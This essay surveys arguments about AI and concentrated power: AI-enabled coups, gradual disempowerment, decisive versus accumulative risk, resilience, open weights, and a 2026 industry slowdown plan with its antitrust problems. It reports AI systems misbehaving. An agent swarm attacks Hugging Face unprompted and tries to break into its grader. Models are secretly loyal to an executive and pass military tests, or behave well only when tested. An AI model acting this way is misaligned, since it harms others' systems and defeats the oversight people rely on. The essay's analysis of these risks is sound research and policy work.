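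The report's financial claims have held up poorly. It called AI a bubble and said that no profitable uses existed or were in sight. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. It made an operating loss in the third, but on revenue of $17 billion, according to a securities filing. This does little to help the companies' critics, because a profitable company is harder to restrain than one about to collapse. Anthropic's growth does show that a newcomer can become one of the giants, though it needed their money and computers.

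### Replacing the people rulers need

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and they can refuse an order. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can also control robots. They describe three dangers:

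- An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader. A president might insist, for instance, that military robots obey the commander-in-chief.
- AI systems could be secretly loyal to someone, much like a human spy.
- A few people could have sole use of the most powerful models.

Secret loyalty could spread from a company to an army in a few steps. A chief executive replaces the company's researchers with AI systems that follow his orders. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation makes its successors loyal to him too. Eventually the army buys robots that run on these models. The robots pass its tests because no outside auditor understands the models as well as the company does. The executive then needs to control only part of the army, since a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening.

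This would require much more capable AI than existed in April 2025, and armies willing to use it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect armies to be cautious, but think that competition with other countries could rush them. The danger from exclusive access can begin without military robots, and events have moved in the direction they feared. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Keeping a dangerous model inside a company protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but it also gives the company's leaders an advantage over everyone else.

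Solving misalignment would not prevent a coup, because a model that reliably did what its developer wanted would be very useful to a developer trying to seize power. If the model had hidden aims, it might later turn on the coup's leader and take power itself. A participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that an attempted coup would make this kind of takeover much easier, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems and would have few humans to keep the systems in check.

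Forethought describes a danger that people with either a structural or an existential framing can recognise. A small group would hold all the power, and might keep it indefinitely if AI systems enforced its wishes. If the coup took place in the country with the best AI, the coup's leaders might come to dominate the rest of the world too.

### When institutions no longer need people

The third account doesn't require anyone to plot to take power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but more because these systems can't function without human work and thought. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken.

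Competition makes this hard to resist. A firm that keeps its human managers may lose to one whose AI systems make faster and better decisions, and a state that keeps human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Companies that profit from the change can use some of the money to lobby for more of it. Culture could change in a similar way. An ideology that ruins its followers has tended to die out with them, but AI systems could go on spreading it without any human followers.

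People might be richer than ever and still lose their influence, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In the worse version, absolute disempowerment, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. This might happen even if a developer aligned every model with its users' wishes, because each user would have good reasons to hand over a little more control.

### A tax base that shifts from wages to capital

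The state is the easiest part of this argument to quantify. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and that most governments depend heavily on taxing their citizens. Suppose a country has a national income of $1,000 billion and taxes wages at 30% and income from capital, such as profits, at 20%. The table shows what happens if labour's share falls to 20% and nothing else changes.

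| $ billion | Labour's share 60% | Labour's share 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 200 |
| Income from capital | 400 | 800 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 60 |
| Tax on income from capital | 80 | 160 |
| Total revenue | 260 | 220 |
| Part of revenue that comes from wages | 69% | 27% |

Now suppose workers demand better schools, which would cost the government $10 billion a year, and threaten a strike that would cut the year's wages by a tenth. At first the strike would cost the government $18 billion in tax, so building the schools is cheaper. When labour's share is 20%, the strike would cost only $6 billion, and a government that cared only about money would refuse. If labour's share is s, the loss in billions of dollars is

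0.3 × 0.1 × 1,000 × s = 30s

This equals the cost of the schools when s is one-third. The real change would probably be sharper, because a strike also reduces profits when machines need people to run them.

However, if national income tripled while labour's share fell to 20%, wages would still be $600 billion and a strike would still cost the government $18 billion. The workers could then get their schools, provided the price of schools had not risen. If that price had also tripled, the government would save money by refusing. In either case, the strike would cost the government less than 3% of its revenue, compared with 7% before. This is an example of relative disempowerment, because the workers earn as much as before but the government has less reason to listen to them.

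Redistribution could replace workers' lost income but not their lost influence. Without growth, after-tax wages would fall from $420 billion to $140 billion. To make up the difference and keep its other spending at $260 billion, the government would have to raise its tax on capital income from 20% to 60%. Households would then get two-thirds of their income from the state, not counting income from any capital they owned. The government could threaten to withhold these payments, and workers would no longer have the leverage they once had from threatening to withhold their labour. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would depend on the state to protect them just as it came to depend on them less.

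Giving everyone shares in AI companies would also help with income, but small shareholders have little to threaten a government with. Ownership may not last either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the advantages.

The paper's real-world evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government's source of income does not determine how it behaves. Voters can remove a government that refuses to build schools, whatever their share of the tax bill. The paper's best answer is that Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army, courts and ministries. No country has yet been able to run without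 its people in all of these roles at once, so history provides only limited evidence of what would happen if one could.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who also co-wrote one of the studies of the distance between AI ethics and AI safety, tries to connect the two framings directly. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. On the *decisive* hypothesis, an abrupt, huge event causes it, typically a superintelligence escaping control. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until something triggers an irreversible collapse.

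In one of her examples of the decisive kind, a thought experiment attributed to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, an AI seizes the Earth's resources to build computers that will prove the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026, Understanding AI reported that a mathematician at Anthropic had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not seize any resources to do this, but that is only weak evidence against the decisive hypothesis, because the AI in the thought experiment is far more powerful and acts without human guidance.

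Her accumulative scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, while governments watch their citizens constantly. Hackers then use AI to attack power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust each other can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

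The weakest step is the last, from a terrible crisis to a permanent one. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than past civilisations were, and points out how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread quickly, but the world recovered from it.

The assumption that technology keeps advancing throughout is also a problem. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios, including Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's, combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a steady loss of human power. In Kasirzadeh's 2040, mass unemployment and unrest might well slow the construction of data centres long before the final collapse. This is less of a problem for Kulveit and colleagues, because in their scenario the economy can keep growing while people lose control of it.

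The distinction joins the two framings for practical purposes. If surveillance and mass unemployment make a catastrophe more likely, someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to prevent them. Kasirzadeh proposes that monitors in different sectors share data about growing disruptions, as financial regulators do, and that the most advanced AI development be centrally controlled to address the decisive risk. A structural critic could support the monitors without believing that the disruptions will end in collapse.

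But the distinction partly relabels structural harms as existential ones, and it leaves some of them out. The scenario includes only social risks that could seriously weaken society as a whole. A Kenyan labeller's low pay is unlikely to do that, and so is a hiring program that suggests lower salaries for women. Kasirzadeh gives people who fear extinction a good reason to take many present harms seriously, but critics who use the structural framing already want to stop these harms, even if they lead to nothing worse.

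### Why restricting AI could make things worse

A government that feared losing control of AI might allow only a few trusted companies to develop it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this would itself concentrate power. They expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, and to remain under human control. They admit they can't be certain, but if they are right, drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would do great damage for little benefit.

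They prefer *resilience*, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents whichever model causes them. An email filter, for example, can stop a fraudulent message no matter which chatbot wrote it. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises the four kinds of resilience in the essay:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society;
- building the technical and political capacity that good defences need;
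- measures that help however AI develops;
- measures that assume people will keep control of AI.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that restriction is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. It fails if someone steals a restricted model or a developer abroad builds an equally good one, whereas if one email filter fails, many other defences remain. They say governments neglect resilience because it requires many agencies to do their ordinary jobs better, and politicians find it easier to justify controlling a few AI companies. Governments that put off this work may have to impose drastic restrictions anyway.

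Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about speed looks weaker than it did in 2025. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan wrote that AI's transformative effects would unfold "over decades". Since then, Benjamin Todd has scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone underestimated progress. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that organisations adopt technology much more slowly than companies invent it. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, so businesses are at least buying AI quickly, even if most have yet to reorganise around it.

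*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a LessWrong reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that gradual effects don't show that a technology is normal, because they may be gradual only at first. It still accepts that the original paper's policy conclusions may be correct, since stronger defences matter even more if AI is unlike anything before it. That seems right up to a point, because better software security would help against both criminals and a misaligned model. But someone who expects superintelligence can object that no defence would hold for long against an opponent more capable than every defender, and a policy of resilience offers no good way to handle that case.

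The argument against drastic intervention doesn't apply to laws on deepfakes, job losses or pollution, as a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out. A structural critic could therefore accept it and still want much stricter regulation. Brennan and colleagues thank Narayanan, Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker, among others, for contributions and feedback. But in his slides Narayanan tells policymakers to "promote diffusion", meaning the wider use of AI, while the AI Now report rejects the industry's whole approach to large-scale AI. People who distrust concentrated power can still disagree about whether the public needs more AI or less.

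### Who should have the most powerful models

Publishing a model's weights seems the obvious way to stop a few companies from controlling it. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta, released a letter supporting such open models in July 2026. More than 270 had signed it by 3 August. Four days after the letter came out, employees of frontier developers warned in another letter that companies might soon automate AI research, and asked the American government to support an international slowdown.

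Scott (2026) argues in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that both letters could leave the industry in charge. Open models would make AI harder to remove from the economy and public life. A managed slowdown could let the few companies that build the most advanced systems define the dangers and write the rules. His point about openness fits the AI Now account. Anyone can download an open model, but most organisations would still run it on NVIDIA's chips or in Microsoft's data centres. Both companies can profit from expensive computing even when the models are free.

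Open release reduces developers' power over users, because a hospital or a small country with a copy of a model keeps it even if the developer changes its prices or policies. But open release might do little about gradual disempowerment. If competition forces firms to replace people, giving every firm a cheap model could make them do so sooner.

Forethought wants powerful models to be shared, but it distinguishes between their capabilities. Its main rule is that no actor should have sole access to a dangerous capability.

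| What the model can do | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Develop weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hack computers | At first, only people who are securing critical systems |
| Do AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Plan political or military strategy | Usually the public; otherwise, a range of independent groups |

The last group could include politicians from every major party, journalists and foreign officials. If all of them had the same AI advice as the president, the president would find it much harder to outwit them.

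Giving people access to a model is different from giving them its weights, however. Forethought also wants developers to monitor how people use powerful models and to train the models to refuse to help with a coup. A company can do both while it runs the model on its own computers. Once it publishes the weights, it can't see what anyone does with them, and users can train the model to stop refusing.

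Suppose a developer has a model that can find serious flaws in hospital software. If only the developer's executives can use it, they gain a dangerous advantage and the hospitals gain nothing. If the developer publishes the weights immediately, criminals can use the model before the hospitals have fixed the flaws. Giving hospitals and software makers six months' access first, with outsiders monitoring how they use it, would avoid the worst of both outcomes. But the developer would still choose who gets access, and might leave out a small clinic in Nairobi. A public body could choose instead, which would answer part of the structural objection without publishing the weights.

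### Demands that both framings could support

The table lists the main demands these texts make of developers, or of governments that would impose them on developers. The last column is a judgement about whether people who hold either framing could support each demand for their own reasons.

| Demand | Text | Could both support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Let outsiders assess models, instead of leaving developers to assess themselves | Brennan and colleagues; Forethought | Yes |
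| Disclose what internal models can do and who uses them | Forethought | Yes |
| Stop even senior executives from using unmonitored models | Forethought | Yes |
| Keep humans in charge of critical decisions | Kulveit and colleagues | Yes |
| Pay progressive taxes on revenue from AI | Kulveit and colleagues | Yes |
| Share data about growing disruptions with monitors in each sector | Kasirzadeh | Yes |
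| Give workers power over how AI develops | Brennan and colleagues | Probably |
| Break up the largest companies | Brennan and colleagues | Often in conflict |
| Put the most advanced development under central control | Kasirzadeh | Often in conflict |
| Avoid restricting AI to a few trusted developers | Narayanan and Kapoor | Often in conflict |

Outside audits have the widest support, though for different reasons. An auditor who can read the training data and the code might find a secret loyalty, a bias against Black applicants or evidence that a model behaves well only during tests. The auditor would have to look for all three, and structural critics would want some say in what the auditor is told to look for. Workers' influence also appeals to existential critics. Forethought wants employees to keep their influence over development even after AI could replace them, because they might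 refuse to help with a coup or expose one.

Central control is the hardest demand to settle. A single government project could reduce racing and better protect its models from theft. But no rival could check its work, so Forethought recommends avoiding such a project unless other dangers make it necessary. Someone who thinks a misaligned superintelligence is likely would accept more of this risk than someone who mainly fears a president with an army of loyal robots.

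Breaking up the largest companies would spread economic power more widely, but it could also create more companies that are afraid to slow down alone. They could agree to slow down together, although such agreements between rivals attract scrutiny under competition law.

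## The companies' 2026 slowdown plan and the antitrust objection

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that AI was advancing too fast and developers should slow down. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to improve their products more slowly, so Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government to permit some of the talks a slowdown would require. Several critics of corporate power replied that he was asking for a cartel. Both sides want somebody to restrain the companies but disagree mainly about who should do it.

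### What led to the plan

*Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than a thousand people at AI companies had backed the July letter asking for an international slowdown. The automation of AI research, which the letter warned about, had already begun at their own companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now deliver eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025. This is a large change in how the company works, but it doesn't imply an eightfold increase in progress, because research also depends on experiments and compute.

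OpenAI then disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and the attack was unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm also tried to break into the program that graded its work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service, though the public learned of this only in September.

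For people who fear loss of control, the attack was the kind of early warning they had predicted, because capable agents had pursued a goal in ways their developer did not intend. It is weaker evidence that AI systems will seek power over humanity, since agents that attack their own grader may be doing so only to get a better grade. Someone using the structural framing could describe the same event as a company letting an unsafe product loose on other people's computers. If OpenAI knew about RubyGems and changed too little, that would be ordinary negligence.

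Around the same time, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) describes what followed as a mass panic. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of AI causing human extinction at more than 10%. Anthropic said it had stopped several efforts by scientists whose research could have led to biological weapons. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and Anthropic attracts people who already worry about extinction, but its employees also see models and test results that outsiders don't.

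### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for his change of mind about speed. One is that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He doesn't explain how he arrived at that estimate, but his argument for more caution would still hold if the true figure were three years.

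The plan has three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of embedded evaluators continuous access, similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
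3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to hosting the evaluators immediately, whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops, and would be free to publish their findings. Amodei thinks the rest of the plan depends on them, since a company has little reason to trust a competitor's promise to slow down if nobody can check it.

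Under "pacing," developers would keep training models but take long enough to make each one safe and have outsiders confirm it. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have learned much about controlling powerful agents from the models of the time. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models deceive, cheat and attack computers, so he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger.

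This is a good reason for slowing down now, but a less convincing criticism of the 2023 pause letter. Its supporters wanted to use the time to write shared safety rules and set up outside audits, both of which Amodei is asking for in 2026.

Sam Altman replied within a day that he agreed and that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, but the post contained no commitment. Two days after the essay, Altman went further and said that OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Altman also postponed OpenAI's public share offering, citing "everything happening with safety".

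### The five principles of November

After Democrats won both houses of Congress, Amodei turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, might still respond coldly to such a bill.

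The most concrete new idea is the speed limit, which would require a developer to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one of 14 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If a developer finishes a model every 120 days and immediately uses it to develop the next one, a 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 12%, and a 90-day wait by at most 75%. The actual slowdown would be smaller because human researchers and older models would keep working during the wait.

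Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees to safety work. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 8% that morning, so investors evidently didn't mind. They may have expected customers to value the caution, or doubted that six weeks would cost much.

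Pacing itself is much vaguer. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) likes the idea of adjusting the speed of development to what institutions can handle, but complains that nobody knows how this would work. A government might limit compute, require a gap between models or make a developer pass certain tests before going on. Each would affect companies differently, so the choice of mechanism would also determine which ones fall behind. A limit on compute, for instance, would hurt a developer that relied on enormous training runs more than one with efficient algorithms.

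People who share Amodei's fears also criticise him. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed law but thinks that Anthropic's own standards are far too low. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which competitors adopt a successful company's good practices, but Mowshowitz answers that a successful company also makes its competitors hurry.

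### Why an agreement to slow down is suspect

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute since 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts read it as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal without asking whether they caused harm. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their good and bad effects on competition.

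Suppose two companies each sell a chatbot to 10 million subscribers, and each is about to release an upgrade worth an extra $5 a month to each subscriber. Each hurries because the one that releases first will take customers from the other. If they agree to wait six weeks, neither loses customers and both can save on compute, but their subscribers miss out on about $140 million of value. If a court accepted that figure as the loss, the companies would owe about $420 million, because plaintiffs can recover triple damages for Sherman Act violations.

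A company that decides on its own to wait six weeks does not violate antitrust law, because Section 1 requires an agreement. Anthropic's November delay is therefore legally much safer than the second step of the September plan. But a company that waits alone may lose customers to a less careful competitor, which is why Amodei wants to coordinate.

Governments have acted against agreements to slow technology before. In 1969 the American government sued the big carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and later settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean their diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers held back technology that protected people, whereas AI developers would hold back technology they consider dangerous. This is an important moral difference, but in each case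 competitors decide among themselves how quickly customers get better products.

Europe may also be harder to satisfy than Washington. In her account of Altman's reply, Constantin notes that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004, so the companies have no one there to ask for a waiver. In her article on Amodei's essay, she adds that he never mentions Europe, although the AI Act's rules on systemic risk already require much of what he describes.

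### How the Supreme Court treated a safety defence

The obvious defence is that slowing down protects the public, but American engineers lost with a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Their society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare bids. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners, which might make bridges and buildings unsafe.

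The Supreme Court accepted that bad engineering is dangerous but rejected the argument. In its view, courts applying the rule of reason must decide whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and they cannot accept a defence based on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Congress had already decided in the Sherman Act that competition generally produces better goods and services, including safer ones. Anyone who thought an industry was an exception had to persuade Congress to change the law.

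Amodei's central argument closely resembles the one the engineers lost with. He writes that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom" and make the risks of AI worse, which amounts to claiming that competition makes a product less safe. A court could well accept that claim in full and still find an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic illegal.

The companies could try to distinguish their case from the engineers'. The engineers' ban covered simple projects as well as dangerous ones, whereas developers could limit only systems that failed a specified safety test. They could also argue that common tests help the market because customers buy more of a product they trust. This might work for standards, but it is a poor defence of a cap on the rate of progress, whose whole purpose is to weaken competition over speed.

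### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in a federal court in northern California six days after Amodei published his essay. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI agreed to improve their products more slowly. They want triple damages, a jury trial and an order forbidding the agreement, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

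The plaintiffs argue from public statements, without leaked emails or secret witnesses, that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the proposal and Altman's reply as the acceptance. They cite Amodei's statement that some of the talks would need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence that OpenAI went ahead regardless. They do not claim that anyone invented the safety concerns, and they have little need to after the 1978 decision.

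The plaintiffs' case is weak on whether the companies agreed to slow down. Altman publicly agreed to admit evaluators, which doesn't limit anyone's output. Lehane confirmed that the companies were working together, but they could do that on security without promising to delay a product. Musk's post is even weaker evidence. The plaintiffs also have to show that the agreement caused them a loss, which is hard to measure when the model hasn't been released.

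A federal case filed in September would normally still be months from trial. It may already affect behaviour, because company lawyers tend to advise against talks that could become evidence. It would harm safety if the suit discouraged the companies from discussing dangerous incidents, which they can probably do lawfully.

### Evaluators without the power to punish

Dave Karpf, a frequent critic of essays by technology executives, accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) that the industry would be supervising itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and take them seriously because the government can impose enormous fines, whereas Anthropic can remove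 its evaluators.

Karpf also asks who pays the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If an evaluator has the same skills as the people at the next desk but earns a fifth as much, about $80,000, she will eventually apply for one of their jobs, and she may hesitate to write a damning report about a future employer. If she earns as much as they do, the money may come from people who have also invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares the situation to that of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts.

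Amodei's best reply is that he doesn't want the arrangement to remain voluntary. In June, he supported a framework that would give government a larger role, on the grounds that publishing safety practices was no longer enough. The September essay called on governments to require evaluators at other companies, and the November essay includes them in the proposed law. Karpf is therefore unfair when he says that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, though his criticism does fit the current arrangement.

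A law would not automatically stop companies from paying their own assessors either. From 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, required Facebook to get outside assessments of how it handled personal data. Facebook hired and paid the assessor, which found Facebook's privacy controls effective. The period it assessed included much of the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained data on tens of millions of users.

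Congress could deal with this fairly cheaply. It could fund evaluators through a levy on developers, have a public agency choose them, and bar them for, say, two years from working for any company they had assessed. Ten evaluators paid $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, about what Anthropic took in every half hour in the third quarter of 2026. Finding enough qualified people whom the developers have not already hired would be harder.

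Even the weak version has some value, because an evaluator who can publish can tell a regulator, a court or a journalist about something that would otherwise have stayed inside the company. METR, Amodei's example of an evaluation group, published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. Karpf cites a blogger, SE Gyges, who considers METR too small and too dependent on Anthropic's goodwill to be a meaningful check. That may be right, but a small check is better than none as long as nobody uses it as an excuse for not passing a law.

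In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share offering, and argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned. Anthropic has since gone public at $83 a share. Amodei could answer that the founders' special share keeps investors from forcing a release, but that share protects his judgement from the market without giving anyone else a way to correct it.

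### Safety talks without an exemption

Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) sets out how to structure safety talks until there is better leadership in Washington. The case against an exemption is that it removes a protection the public may want back. Executives who may legally meet to discuss the timing of their models can easily start discussing prices, customers or how to exclude a new competitor, and outsiders would struggle to find out.

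Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives developers more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance and say whether it would object. Since 1984 a federal statute has given some protection to joint research, and Congress extended it in 2004 to organisations that write technical standards. Companies may also lobby the government together, even for a law that would slow them all down.

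Antitrust specialists also make the opposing case. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that uncertainty about the law discourages useful cooperation on safety and that policymakers could give clearer protection. It calls a coordinated pause the hardest case. The Justice Department's approval would not help much, because it is only a statement of what the department intends to do and wouldn't stop four consumers from suing.

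The table gives a rough judgement of the risk for different kinds of agreement.

| What developers might agree to do | Antitrust risk | A way to do it without a waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about attacks and dangerous behaviour | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans | Share warnings through a public agency |
| Admit embedded evaluators | Low | Each company can do it alone |
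| Use common safety tests | Moderate, since expensive tests could exclude small competitors | Write the tests in an open standards body |
| Delay models or limit the rate of progress | High | Pass a law that sets the limit for everyone |

Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that a bipartisan bill Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July would protect the sharing of information about threats. That exemption seems sensible and narrow, but it would not protect an agreement to delay models.

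Hanley and Rao are therefore right about most of what developers need to discuss, but they are wrong if they think talks without an exemption could produce a binding slowdown. Congress could impose one without an exemption by setting a speed limit, since each company would then be obeying the law and wouldn't need to make a deal with its competitors. The Supreme Court recommended this route to the engineers. The November principles follow it more closely than the September essay did, which makes the waiver less important than it first seemed.

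The waiver still matters while Congress does nothing. Someone who believes a catastrophic swarm could appear within a year may not want to wait for a bill. Hanley and Rao could fairly reply that an exemption would also have to pass Congress, and that if Congress can agree on one, it might as well vote on a speed limit.

### Whether existing law is enough

Wimbish and Dayen, writing in *The American Prospect*, ask why anyone should panic when the government could use existing laws. They suspect that money is the real reason for the slowdown. Developers are spending investors' money very quickly, and each could spend less on training if its competitors promised to do the same. In their view, Amodei was proposing "cartelization", and the biggest companies were already starting it by setting up an organisation to regulate themselves.

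The financial motive is plausible but hard to separate from the stated one, because a company that feared extinction and a company that was short of cash would both want their competitors to slow down. How each acted when its competitors refused would be better evidence of its motive. Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks on its own, which counts a little in its favour, although a company with a lead and expensive computing contracts might not find that much of a sacrifice.

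Karpf reports that Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, has argued that the agency could be much more aggressive in enforcing the rules and holding AI companies liable for harm. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer promised safeguards it didn't have, the agency could seek an order requiring them, with years of supervision and heavy fines for violations. Facebook paid $5 billion for violating such an order. Because this approach would need no new statute, the industry would have no chance to help write one.

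David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, reached a partly similar conclusion from the other side of politics. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return, and said product liability should discipline the industry instead of a system of approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The EU will test part of this idea from 9 December 2026, when its new strict liability rules will cover software. A victim will not have to prove that the maker was careless.

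Existing law only partly covers the attack on Hugging Face. A person who broke into the company's computers could go to prison, but the main American hacking statute requires intent, and OpenAI apparently didn't intend the attack. Hugging Face could sue for negligence. But the compensation would be small because the damage was small, even if the swarm had come close to doing something far worse, so liability gives a company little reason to learn from a near miss.

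Liability also works badly when the damage exceeds the company's assets. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer can't pay more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It would refuse to spend $2 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, although the precaution would save society $5 billion on average. After human extinction, nobody could collect compensation.

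Amodei accepts liability but thinks it is not enough. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that a federal law should not weaken existing liability, that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued, and that states should mostly be free to go further. This answers much of Khan's argument but not her point about urgency, because the FTC could begin an investigation long before Congress agrees on a bill, if the agency's present leadership were willing.

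### What safety engineers already know

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to the idea that AI companies need time to invent a science of safety. Engineers already have one and use it for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. They define what a system is for and where it will operate, list the ways it could hurt people, and decide how often each failure would be tolerable. The maker must show that the system meets those limits before anyone uses it. Khlaaf has long argued that AI developers skip these steps and apply the word "safety" to tests of a model's abilities and its agreement with human values.

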